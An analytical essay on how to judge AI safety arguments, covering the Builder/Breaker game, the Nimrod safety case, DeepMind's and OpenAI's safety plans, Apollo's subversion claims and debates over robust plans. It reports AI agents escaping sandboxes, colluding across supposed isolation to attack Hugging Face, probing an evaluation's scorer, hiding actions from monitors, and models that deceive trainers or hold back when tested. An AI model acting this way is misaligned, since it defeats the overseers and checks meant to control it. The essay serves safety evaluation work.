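In a worst-case game, a counterexample with a 90% probability counts the same as one with a 0.001% probability. That is reasonable for choosing what to research, but a developer deciding whether to release a system usually needs to know how likely each counterexample is.

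Demski thinks that the players can handle this by changing what Builder tries to prove. If she claims only that a catastrophe is improbable, she can answer a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it improbable. In one of his examples, Builder says that at least one of several coin tosses will come up heads, and Breaker replies that they could all come up tails. With ten fair coins, the probability of this is

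(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

which may be too high if the stakes are large. With a billion coins, it is one in a number with about 301 million digits, so Builder can ignore it.

Breaker could then attack the assumption that the coins are fair and independent. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone has supplied only two-tailed coins, the risk of getting all tails is at least one in a million, however many coins are used.

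Builder also has to consider whether an improbable counterexample belongs to a larger family. Suppose a museum's security depends on a guard staying at the door all night. Breaker suggests he might leave to help an injured cyclist, which happens on only one night in 5,000. But he might also leave because of a burst pipe, a call from his daughter or a fight across the street. If there are 40 such reasons, each equally rare, he leaves on up to one night in 125, or about three nights a year. Forbidding him to help cyclists would barely reduce that number, but a second guard would cover all 40 reasons.

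Demski wants Breaker to look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible. A small technical objection is usually a good sign for the plan, because it suggests that Breaker found nothing wrong with the plan as a whole. Sometimes, though, Breaker senses that a plan is hopeless but can find only small faults. Demski thinks Breaker should still report them. If Breaker's sense is wrong, Builder can repair the faults, and if it is right, Breaker will at least rule out one version of the plan after another.

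If Breaker instead finds a gap in the reasoning, Builder cannot respond that one of her assumptions is probably true. She has to fill the gap by arguing in more detail or stating a further assumption.

### Turner's objection

Turner's main complaint was that the game can lead researchers away from good ideas. Each time Breaker raises a speculative danger, Builder designs around it. After several rounds, Builder may be exploring only a few contorted plans and have lost touch with the real problem.

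He gave the example of an AI that first learns by predicting and imitating, then gets a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. He conjectured that it would begin this second stage with a concept of diamonds but without a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen its tendency to seek diamonds. Once the AI was earning rewards this way, training would put little pressure on it to desire the rewards themselves.

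Turner accepted that this might be wrong, but he thought players of the game too often conclude that simple reinforcement learning "obviously" won't work, when they should ask which training conditions lead an AI to model its feedback. Researchers could investigate this by finding the concepts a trained network uses to make decisions and tracking which ones the rewards strengthen. He agreed that someone who had to choose a plan tomorrow should add up the current probabilities. But someone choosing what to study can collect evidence first, and should not discard an approach because of a doubt that an experiment might resolve.

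Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument. He compared the game to exploring a tree of options, where a player who gets stuck on one branch can go back to another that had looked less promising. In his view, people who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing badly. He also agreed that when Breaker uncovers a testable assumption, Builder can respond by testing it.

Turner then said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. He also confirmed that most of his point had been about the value of experiments.

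They still disagreed about how much an experiment can show. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments of this kind, because he did not see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to highly capable future ones. He compared this to guessing the land beyond the next hill after surveying only the near side. He thought Turner's beliefs fitted a picture in which humans, current AI and future AI are all fairly similar, and he was unwilling to assume that.

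Suppose both men think there is a 50% chance that a future AI trained in Turner's way would manipulate its feedback. An experiment on a current model then finds no manipulation. If there is a 90% chance that the future AI will behave like the current one, and otherwise the experiment has no bearing on it, the risk falls to 5%. If that chance is only 20%, the risk falls to 40%. Repeating the experiment on other current models would do little to settle whether 90% or 20% is right, although finding the same result across models of very different sizes would give some support to 90%.

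The two also disagreed about what to expect in advance. Demski argued that a large enough untrained network may contain, by chance, a small part that models the training process, as well as a part that does what the developers want. Training would then have to favour the second part over the first. Turner expected that it would, because the simplest changes that quickly improve the score mostly don't involve modelling the training process. He also thought Demski's argument proved too much, since it would apply to every possible way of scoring an AI, even a perfect one.

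Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would nearly solve the problem of AI systems that deceive their trainers, but he knew of nobody who had found one. The shortest program that fits a large amount of data about our world may well model the world, including the training process. He expected that developers would need scoring methods based on the network's internals, not only its outputs.

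Turner is right that a counterexample is a poor reason to abandon an approach that researchers can easily test. But a developer who relies on the test result in a safety argument still has to state the assumption that "the larger system will behave like the smaller one in this respect" and give reasons for believing it. Christiano's position is close to both men's. He likes to start with theory, but he gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only experiments will matter, and he wants people to do both kinds of work in parallel.

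### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence's recent safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had started from their conclusion. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

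That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the early flights took place under easier conditions than the later ones. In his lecture *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. From the late 1990s, the air force flew them more intensively, while the aircraft aged and their retirement date kept moving back.

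Somebody looking for a counterexample might have asked what would happen if fuel leaked near the hot pipes, in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft were well placed to ask, but they took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off while 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still unresolved or lacked proper protection.

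The project had an independent adviser, but this did not ensure that anybody tried hard to break the argument. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names the company QinetiQ as adviser to the staff of the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry who wrote the safety case. The summary concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

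Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They tended to contain arguments that an aircraft was safe but no examination of why it might not be, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. A witness to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had likewise said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave also cites the York safety engineer Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs one person who can develop it and another who can challenge its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing.

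The Review recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house and give crews and maintainers a major role. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, says the inquiry also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

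### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a more basic problem than careless authors. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists her 2011 criticism that safety cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of noticing and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry about AI researchers whose job is to argue for safety.

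Leveson's criticism also applies to the people who read the safety case. According to Andrew Rae's summary in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argues that the regulator adopts the mindset of those who present the evidence and stops acting as their adversary. If that is right, adding a reviewer may not help, because the reviewer starts by reading a long, well-organised case for one side.

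Peter Ladkin, who studies system safety at Bielefeld University, was not convinced and asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he added that some companies present the same evidence for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. He saw no difference in how the assessors approached it and no systematic bias. He granted that people may accept a safety case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it. He considered this a real bias, but not confirmation bias.

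Ladkin relied on his own experience with assessors, who might share a bias that he could not see. Nimrod does not establish Leveson's charge either, because a team that believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. To show that safety cases make bias worse, somebody would have to compare them with another way of regulating similar systems.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms as mistaken, such as the belief that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that hardly anyone has established whether safety activities of any kind are effective or worth their cost. This is a fair answer to critics who would hold only safety cases to that standard, but it gives a developer no reason to think her reviewers will find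 what she has missed.

The limited direct evidence suggests that reviewers miss many flaws. In the survey by Greenwell and colleagues, two people read a safety case for European airspace, and one found only 40% of the fallacies the other had found. Even if every fallacy were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, five readers with a 40% detection rate would together miss about 8%.

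A developer could estimate how many errors her reviewers miss by planting some in a draft. Suppose she plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft contained about 20 genuine errors and about eight remain. The planted errors are probably more obvious than the genuine ones, because she can only plant kinds of error she already knows about, and in that case the estimate is too low.

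## Published AI safety arguments judged by the five tests

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that states its assumptions. Dickens drew his eight conditions from this plan. The paper defines severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It covers AI systems that do at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

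They state four background assumptions:

1. They "do not see any fundamental blockers" that would limit AI systems to human-level abilities.
2. They find it "plausible" that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030.
3. They also find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and start "a runaway positive feedback loop" of faster progress.
4. They rely on approximate continuity, meaning roughly that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

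Dewar would ask what happens to the plan if each assumption is false. If AI systems never surpass people, arrive after 2030 or never speed up research, developers face an easier problem than the one they prepared for. Being wrong about 2030 could still do harm, because the short timeline is a reason to choose protections that developers can quickly add to current systems. Shah and colleagues say other approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

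The plan may fail if continuity is false. Shah and colleagues use continuity to justify testing their approach on each generation of AI, correcting any assumption that breaks down as capabilities improve, and preparing only for the next several increases in scale. They admit that a single jump from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

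### What continuity leaves out

The assumption concerns general capabilities, but a particular dangerous ability can appear suddenly while general capabilities improve smoothly. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. If the next model completes each step 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 36% of the time. A developer who measured only the whole attack would see a sudden jump, which they might have predicted by also measuring the steps.

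Continuity also describes how capabilities change with inputs, not with time, so tests can come too late even if progress is continuous. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every six months and takes six weeks to test each one. If automated research cuts the six months to two weeks, the company will have trained three newer generations by the time it gets the results.

The plan therefore also relies on the assumptions that developers measure the abilities that could become dangerous and that they finish testing one generation before they depend on the next. Shah and colleagues recognise that time is short and suggest that AI systems may have to do more of the safety work. A developer who follows this suggestion also has to assume that she can trust that work.

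### The argument against misuse

To assess the protections on a finished model, Shah and colleagues suggest that developers try to misuse it themselves. They would aim for "proxy harm", a harmless stand-in for the real thing, such as getting the model to break into a computer the developer owns. If the developers cannot cause proxy harm, then outsiders should not be able to cause actual harm. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive, because outsiders may put in much more effort. We can write out a fuller version:

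1. The developer's list of threats includes every way in which a user could cause severe harm with the model.
2. Anyone who could cause a harm on the list could also cause the matching proxy harm.
3. If any outsider could cause a proxy harm, the red team would have caused it during testing.
4. The red team caused no proxy harm.
5. Outsiders always face protections at least as strong as those the red team faced.
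6. Therefore no user will cause severe harm with the model.

The argument is valid. If a user caused severe harm, premises 1 and 2 imply that they could also have caused a proxy harm. By premises 3 and 5, the red team would then have caused it too, which contradicts premise 4. Premise 5 also requires that nobody steals the model and runs it without its protections.

Premise 1 is doubtful because Shah and colleagues ask developers to describe only the most plausible routes to harm. But premise 3 is probably the weakest. Suppose that finding a way around the protections takes 10,000 hours of searching on average, and that each hour has the same chance of success. A red team that spends 1,000 hours has about a 10% chance of finding one. If 10,000 outsiders spend ten hours each, at least one of them almost certainly will.

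Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the protections, or by loosening them during the test. They also want the red team kept separate from the people who built the protections, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. In the example, these advantages would have to make each hour of the red team's work worth 100 hours of an outsider's. If they made it worth only ten, the red team would still miss the weakness about 37% of the time.

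A developer could measure this advantage by asking two equally skilled groups to look for the same known weakness, giving only one group the design documents, and comparing how long they take. She could also plant weaknesses of varying difficulty and see how many the red team finds. After release, she could check whether the red team had already found the methods that outsiders discover. This last comparison is the most realistic, but it comes too late to protect the model's first users.

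When a model is too weak to cause the harm, a developer can use a shorter argument, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case. It does not depend on protections, so there are fewer ways for it to fail. But developers will lose this option as models become more capable, unless they learn how to remove dangerous abilities, which Shah and colleagues say has so far proved elusive.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than line 6. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. They aim to reduce risk to "adequate levels", but "adequate" has the same fault as Amber's "sufficient". Anthropic's researchers set a clearer target when they sketched safety cases in 2024. They thought that an argument should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe,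 though a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible.

The plan also addresses only two of the four sources of risk that Shah and colleagues identify: misuse by people, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It leaves out honest mistakes by AI systems, which they think are much less likely to cause severe harm, and "structural" risks, which arise from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Severe harm could therefore still occur even if the plan worked perfectly.

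### The Hugging Face incident

Shah and colleagues say that developers should try to misuse their models "while avoiding actual harm". This assumes that a test cannot harm anyone outside it. That assumption proved false in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

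The failed assumption was that agents under test were isolated, both from the outside world and from one another. The safety of outsiders depended on the agents being isolated from the outside world. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two developments that underscored the growing risks of capable AI systems: this incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of the company's next model.

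The meaning of the test results also depended on isolation. The 3/*n* rule for clean records requires independent tests, so 1,200 agents that share what they learn can't be counted as 1,200 tests. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If agents know how a scorer works, a high score may no longer measure the intended ability.

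Much of OpenAI's research had relied on the same assumption. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed workloads individually before letting them resume.

The assumption that the sandbox would contain the agents was easy to see, because a sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate untrusted software. But the assumption was doubtful, because agents that are good at hacking can search for a way out. Weaker models had stayed inside, but that was poor evidence that these agents would.

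OpenAI also seems to have had few backups for some of its tests. Help Net Security reports that after the incident, the company expanded its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier training to more of the work in which models use tools. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". It now uses several layers of protection, trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

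Relying on monitoring means assuming that the agents cannot do serious damage before they are stopped. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical boundaries, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents could therefore continue for an hour, in which 1,200 agents would do as much work as one agent does in 50 days.

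OpenAI found another false assumption that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A longer task gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each step carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of this, the chance that it happens at least once is 2% in a 20-step test but 86% in a 2,000-step task.

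### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

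The guidelines list practices that a safety case should include, but they are not a safety case themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the technical ones:

- Developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting mistakes in their tasks, and check the training data both by hand and with AI agents.
- Automated graders cannot see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model might learn to hide what the graders penalise.
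- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- They attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

Somebody still has to state an assumption even when a practice supports it. Hiding the reasoning from graders supports the assumption that "the model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do", but that assumption could be false for other reasons, for example because the model can plan an action without writing anything down. The threshold for recognising tests is more useful to a reviewer because, like Dewar's signpost, it shows when an assumption about the tests has become doubtful.

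Testing a sandbox by having a partly trained model attack it relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the finished model will not be much better at escaping than the partly trained one, which resembles DeepMind's continuity assumption. The second is that the partly trained model really tries to escape. If it recognises the test and holds back, the sandbox will seem stronger than it is.

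The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Those responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but also a reason not to report a flaw in it.

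Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. They include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This gives somebody the role of Breaker. Mowshowitz thinks the full list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks.

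His doubt is about the fourth test, because developers could follow every practice on the list without explaining why the practices together make a catastrophe unlikely. Similarly, a restaurant could wash its knives, check its fridge and train its cooks without showing a guest with an allergy that these precautions make the sauce safe to eat.

Mowshowitz would also count failed attempts at misconduct as incidents. This is sensible for the same reason that OpenBSD's developers take crashes seriously. An agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox has caused no harm, but it has shown that its developers were wrong to think it would not try.

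The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI described a broader process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. To pass the fifth test, OpenAI would have to state what level of risk "sufficient" allows.

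### Four claims for outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the plans of one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

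1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims are more specific than "the model is aligned", and evidence could disprove each one, except where the second uses the word "strong". Apollo would have to replace that word with something measurable, such as the proportion of deliberately trained subversive models that its tests detect.

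The evidence for the second and third claims depends partly on the fourth. If nobody could detect subversion, the tests and the records of internal use would look clean whether or not it had happened. Suppose the chance of subversion is 5%. If assessors would notice it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If they would notice it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 4%. The fourth claim therefore deserves the most attention, although a model's actions may sometimes reveal subversion even if its reasoning does not.

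The first claim provides partly separate support, because Apollo can examine what the training rewarded without waiting for a model to misbehave. But all four claims could be true of a model that starts to subvert in a new situation after release. To reach a conclusion about the future, OpenAI would need to argue that such a change is unlikely.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less access than employees, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same access. Readers of the reports therefore need to know what the assessors could see.

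### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method behind it. AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully. Feakins and colleagues argue that this success gives no reason to expect the same in AI if researchers don't use the techniques those industries developed.

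Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Clymer and colleagues, for example, wrote specifically about deployment decisions, though they added that others could adapt their framework to training. Engineers would start earlier: managers might reject a design whose reasoning people cannot read, or a team might change the training so that a model learns less about biological and chemical weapons.

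The Hugging Face incident supports this complaint because the harm happened during a test. A safety argument that covered the model only from its release onward could not have prevented it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint, since they call for documentation before training continues.

The complaint applies to some AI researchers more than others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design and training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that the wider literature uses rigorous methods of evaluation.

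They also object when researchers write separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Greenwell and colleagues found a similar fault in the safety case for European airspace, which left out the handovers between areas. OpenAI's reviews at three stages could have the same gap. If the research team relies on the sandbox because it does not yet trust the model's alignment, somebody has to establish that alignment before the model leaves the sandbox.

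Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for supporting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. A test result cannot establish that claim on its own. The developer also has to argue that the test covered the relevant attacks and measured the model's full capability. The words "no risk" make the claim even harder to defend.

One of the weaker objections, from Feakins and colleagues, is that engineers have usually kept safety and security separate, so a "national security safety case" would surprise them. But an AI developer who has to consider attackers may have good reason to combine the two.

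Feakins and colleagues also dislike the proposal that a regulator should read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. But those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection does not show that a second, critical document would be unhelpful.

AI developers also can't simply copy the older methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* agrees that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management. But it adds that most AI-specific standards were written for narrow systems, and that scientists have not yet reached a stable consensus about frontier AI. There is also little evidence for the established methods, as Feakins's co-author Habli has conceded elsewhere.

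### RobotCorp and the people who decide

A manager who does not understand a good safety argument can still make a bad decision with it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) fear that this is becoming more common. A good safety case used to be enough to show that its authors understood the system, but companies are now under pressure to decide quickly, and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody really understands.

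Barrett and colleagues propose two additional documents. The first describes the decision, how the decision-maker has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. It also explains why this account is good enough. The argument must be logical and based on facts, its simplifications must be "true enough" for the decision, and any disagreement with outside sources must be explained.

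In the second document, the manager argues that she understands enough. For each of the four subjects, she gives evidence that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters.

The researchers tried this on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent to write software for its products. The researchers considered the danger that the agent might scheme, partly because DeepMind had already published a safety case about scheming that RobotCorp might use as part of its own.

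Working through the example led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They raised three doubts about RobotCorp's claim that concerned taking the agent offline. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, and the agent might become more capable during the period the claim covered. Products that RobotCorp had already shipped, such as a robot in a customer's factory, might also keep running the agent's code after the agent was taken offline.

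A similar problem arises when developers use one model's outputs to train or grade another. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers make all such uses of a misaligned model easy to trace, so that they can undo its influence.

RobotCorp's managers would also need information they cannot produce themselves. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose models they buy, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Without a safety case, a customer has to guess at the model's tendencies or assume the worst.

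The researchers applied the method to a second argument, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This argument involves much greater uncertainty, so the evidence may have to be theoretical arguments instead of measurements. They found that arguments contain simplifications at every level of uncertainty. They also suggest that even learning that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI may be useful to a decision-maker.

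A manager could examine DeepMind's simplifying assumption of continuity in this way. Nobody thinks progress is perfectly smooth, so she would ask how large a jump could be with the safety argument still holding, and whether a jump that size is plausible before the next round of tests.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for managers, but nobody has taken them yet. The trials show that people can write the documents and may discover problems by doing so, but not that a manager who passes the tests makes better decisions. Such a manager might understand a bad argument and still approve it under commercial pressure.

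### Results

The table applies the five tests to DeepMind's plan, OpenAI's September guidelines and the four claims that Apollo is assessing.

| Test | Shah and colleagues' plan | OpenAI's guidelines | Apollo's four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Four stated, but not that testing keeps pace | Practices listed; many assumptions left implicit | Four clear claims, apart from the word "strong" |
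| Plausible assumptions | Continuity is doubtful for single abilities | Isolation failed in July 2026 | Not yet assessed |
| Few assumptions | Many, with some backups | Many, with some backups | Few, but two depend partly on a third |
| Sound steps | The step from red-teaming to overall risk is incomplete | No argument yet connects the practices to safety | A step from past to future behaviour is missing |
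| Meaningful guarantee | "Adequate" risk, from two of four sources | None yet; covers only reinforcement learning | Useful findings, but no limit on risk |

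## Whether AI safety should demand robust plans

A developer whose safety argument fails one of Demski's tests can stop until she has a better argument, or go ahead because the alternatives look worse. Demski thinks AI safety requires robust plans. Others would take whatever steps reduce the risk most, even if nobody can show that the result is safe.

A robust argument can have a probabilistic conclusion, so the dispute over whether to demand robust plans is not about certainty. A surgeon might tell a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death, because 100 of the last 5,000 similar patients died. A trainee might give the same figure because the operation seems fairly safe to him, but only the surgeon has shown what the estimate is based on.

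In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski says that certainty about averting a catastrophe is virtually impossible, so the final safety argument has to include probabilities. He still wants the argument to specify exactly what we must assume and what those assumptions give us. Clymer and colleagues likewise let developers assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

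The two policies lead to different choices only when no available option has a robust argument behind it. Demski imagines somebody with no training in bridge design who has one day to draw up plans for a bridge that won't fall down. That person should probably deliver nothing. But if the river is rising and fifty people are stranded on the far bank, the same design may be worth trying, because doing nothing could also kill people.

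### The case for the demand

Demski's comments and Yudkowsky's essays supply four premises for the demand:

1. People may be unable to recover from a failure.
2. A highly capable system will expose false assumptions in the plan.
3. Experience with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
4. Developers can wait until they have a robust plan.

Together they make a strong case for waiting, but critics have objected to each of them.

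### One attempt or many

Demski demands so much rigour mainly because failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. Somebody who can keep trying doesn't need a very good plan. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a hundred years which ideas for controlling AI worked.

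He asks for less care when a failure would do little damage. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the dialogue about passwords, is about a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Coral accepts that if a product can't destroy anything important, its makers may do best to fix bugs as they appear. She asks whether the drones carry only a limited part of the company's money, and whether anyone checks paper receipts each day. If so, the company could survive a theft and would soon notice it. Amber, who has invested in the company, admits it has no such protection.

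The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that a misaligned AI would be so hard to survive. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Similarly, superintelligent systems that follow human instructions could hold back those that don't, provided the defenders have more resources. Barak concedes that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it were the only one.

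His defence requires most of the other systems to be trustworthy. If ten systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least five are misaligned is only about 3%. But if developers train all ten by the same method, and one mistake in it would affect them all, that chance could be as high as 20%.

Demski concedes in a footnote that someone who doubts the arguments for AI risk will naturally doubt that researchers need robust plans. That is reasonable only if the doubter is very confident. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will never cause an irreversible catastrophe still thinks there is a 5% chance that it will, and needs some other reason to accept that chance.

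### Agents that look for a way out

The second premise has some direct evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration of its own services. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Because OpenAI had told them to try to escape, the exercise doesn't show that they would have tried without being asked.

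A developer might answer that not every barrier has to hold if she can catch an agent that gets past one. Barak considers detection even more important than prevention where the danger is greatest, and he quotes a former colleague's remark that burglars stay away because of the alarm, not the lock. An attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once to get a forbidden answer, but he has to avoid detection every time he asks. If a monitor detects 10% of his requests and he needs to make 50, the chance that it misses them all is about 0.5%.

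That calculation assumes that the monitor sees every request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In its own exercise, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. Detection therefore seems useful as a second defence, but not as the only one.

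### Lessons from weaker systems

Developers learn about safety from systems too weak to kill them, then have to apply what they learned to systems that could. *AGI Ruin* predicts that some problems will first appear only in the stronger systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. If this problem appears at a typical point, about half of all the problems will appear after it. He says he guesses that it does only because he knows nothing that would place it earlier or later.

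Barak expects the opposite because he thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, developers can test safety methods on today's models, and he doubts that a method that shows no sign of working now will work later. Turner similarly thinks experiments could settle much of what the game of Builder and Breaker treats as uncertain.

If Barak is right about scaling, a method that fails today will probably also fail in the future. But a safety argument needs to rule out the possibility that a method works today and fails later.

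Yudkowsky accepts that developers could deliberately produce some later problems early and study them. For this to be enough, they would have to predict all of the problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system. If ten serious problems lie ahead and developers have an independent 90% chance of dealing with each in this way, they have only about a 35% chance of dealing with all ten. The method is still well worth using, because without it they would first meet all ten in a dangerous system.

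### Can developers wait?

When Demski was asked what he would do if he had to choose a plan tomorrow, he said that ideally nobody would create powerful AI, "if that's an option". Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that it isn't, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He added that if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

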